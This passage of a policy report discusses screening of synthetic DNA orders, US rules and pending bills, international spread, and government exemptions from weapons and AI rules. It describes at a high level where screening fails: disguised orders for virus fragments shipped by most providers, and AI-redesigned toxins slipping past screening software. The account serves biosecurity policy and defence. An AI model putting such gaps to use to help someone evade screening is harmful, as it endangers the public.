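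The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A certified machine must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rule resembles the one New York and California want for 3D printers, but the market is much smaller and the list of dangerous products is easier to define.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Some suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could withdraw the policy, since Congress has not written it into law. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private customers, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market.

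Biologists disagree about how much the policy will achieve. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which retells a *Science* report, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it does not cover machines already in use, beyond encouraging manufacturers to buy them back. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

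A study released in 2024 shows why verification matters. Esvelt's group at MIT sent disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous virus to 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the study predates the new policy. Repeating it after October 2027 would show whether certified suppliers do better.

AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful. The missed 3% matters when the goal is to stop nearly every attempt. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype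 that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, so that suppliers can recognise them. It would not help with designs from tools that add no watermark.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That is far below 99.9%, so screening needs other defences alongside it. Sentinel Bio also wants policies that leave would-be attackers unsure which suppliers are lax. Regulators would then have to keep some test results secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether screening works.

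### Harm that crosses borders

A wiretapping law can protect Americans even if other countries have none, because most people who would tap an American household's telephone live nearby. But an epidemic that starts anywhere in the world can reach Americans, and hackers can attack them from abroad. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if would-be attackers were spread evenly, an American law that stopped every one at home would still leave about 96 out of 100.

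Controls on vendors can reach beyond the country that imposes them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requirements for selling to American customers could spread screening worldwide, because foreign suppliers would not want to lose the market. The requirements would work only on suppliers that want American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing measures of their own.

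Cooperation between governments would help more. Neither the United States nor China would gain if a private group obtained a deadly pathogen. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue consider whether their governments could work together against misuse of AI by such groups. Sharing warnings should be easier than agreeing on which models to restrict, because it does not require either country to give up a commercial advantage.

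### Governments that exempt themselves

Police can wiretap lawfully with a judge's approval, and any one abuse does limited harm. An exemption for weapons that can kill thousands is far more dangerous, and domestic law rarely restrains a government that wants one. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The laboratory was part of a secret programme that breached the treaty against biological weapons, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

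Bans on governments can still reduce the danger. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the treaty probably limited how much biological weapons influenced world affairs, even though the Soviet Union broke it, since scientists could not admit to working on them and only Syria had recently claimed to have any. But when a ban drives a programme into secrecy, other countries also find it harder to detect and contain accidents.

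AI rules already contain exemptions of this kind. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.
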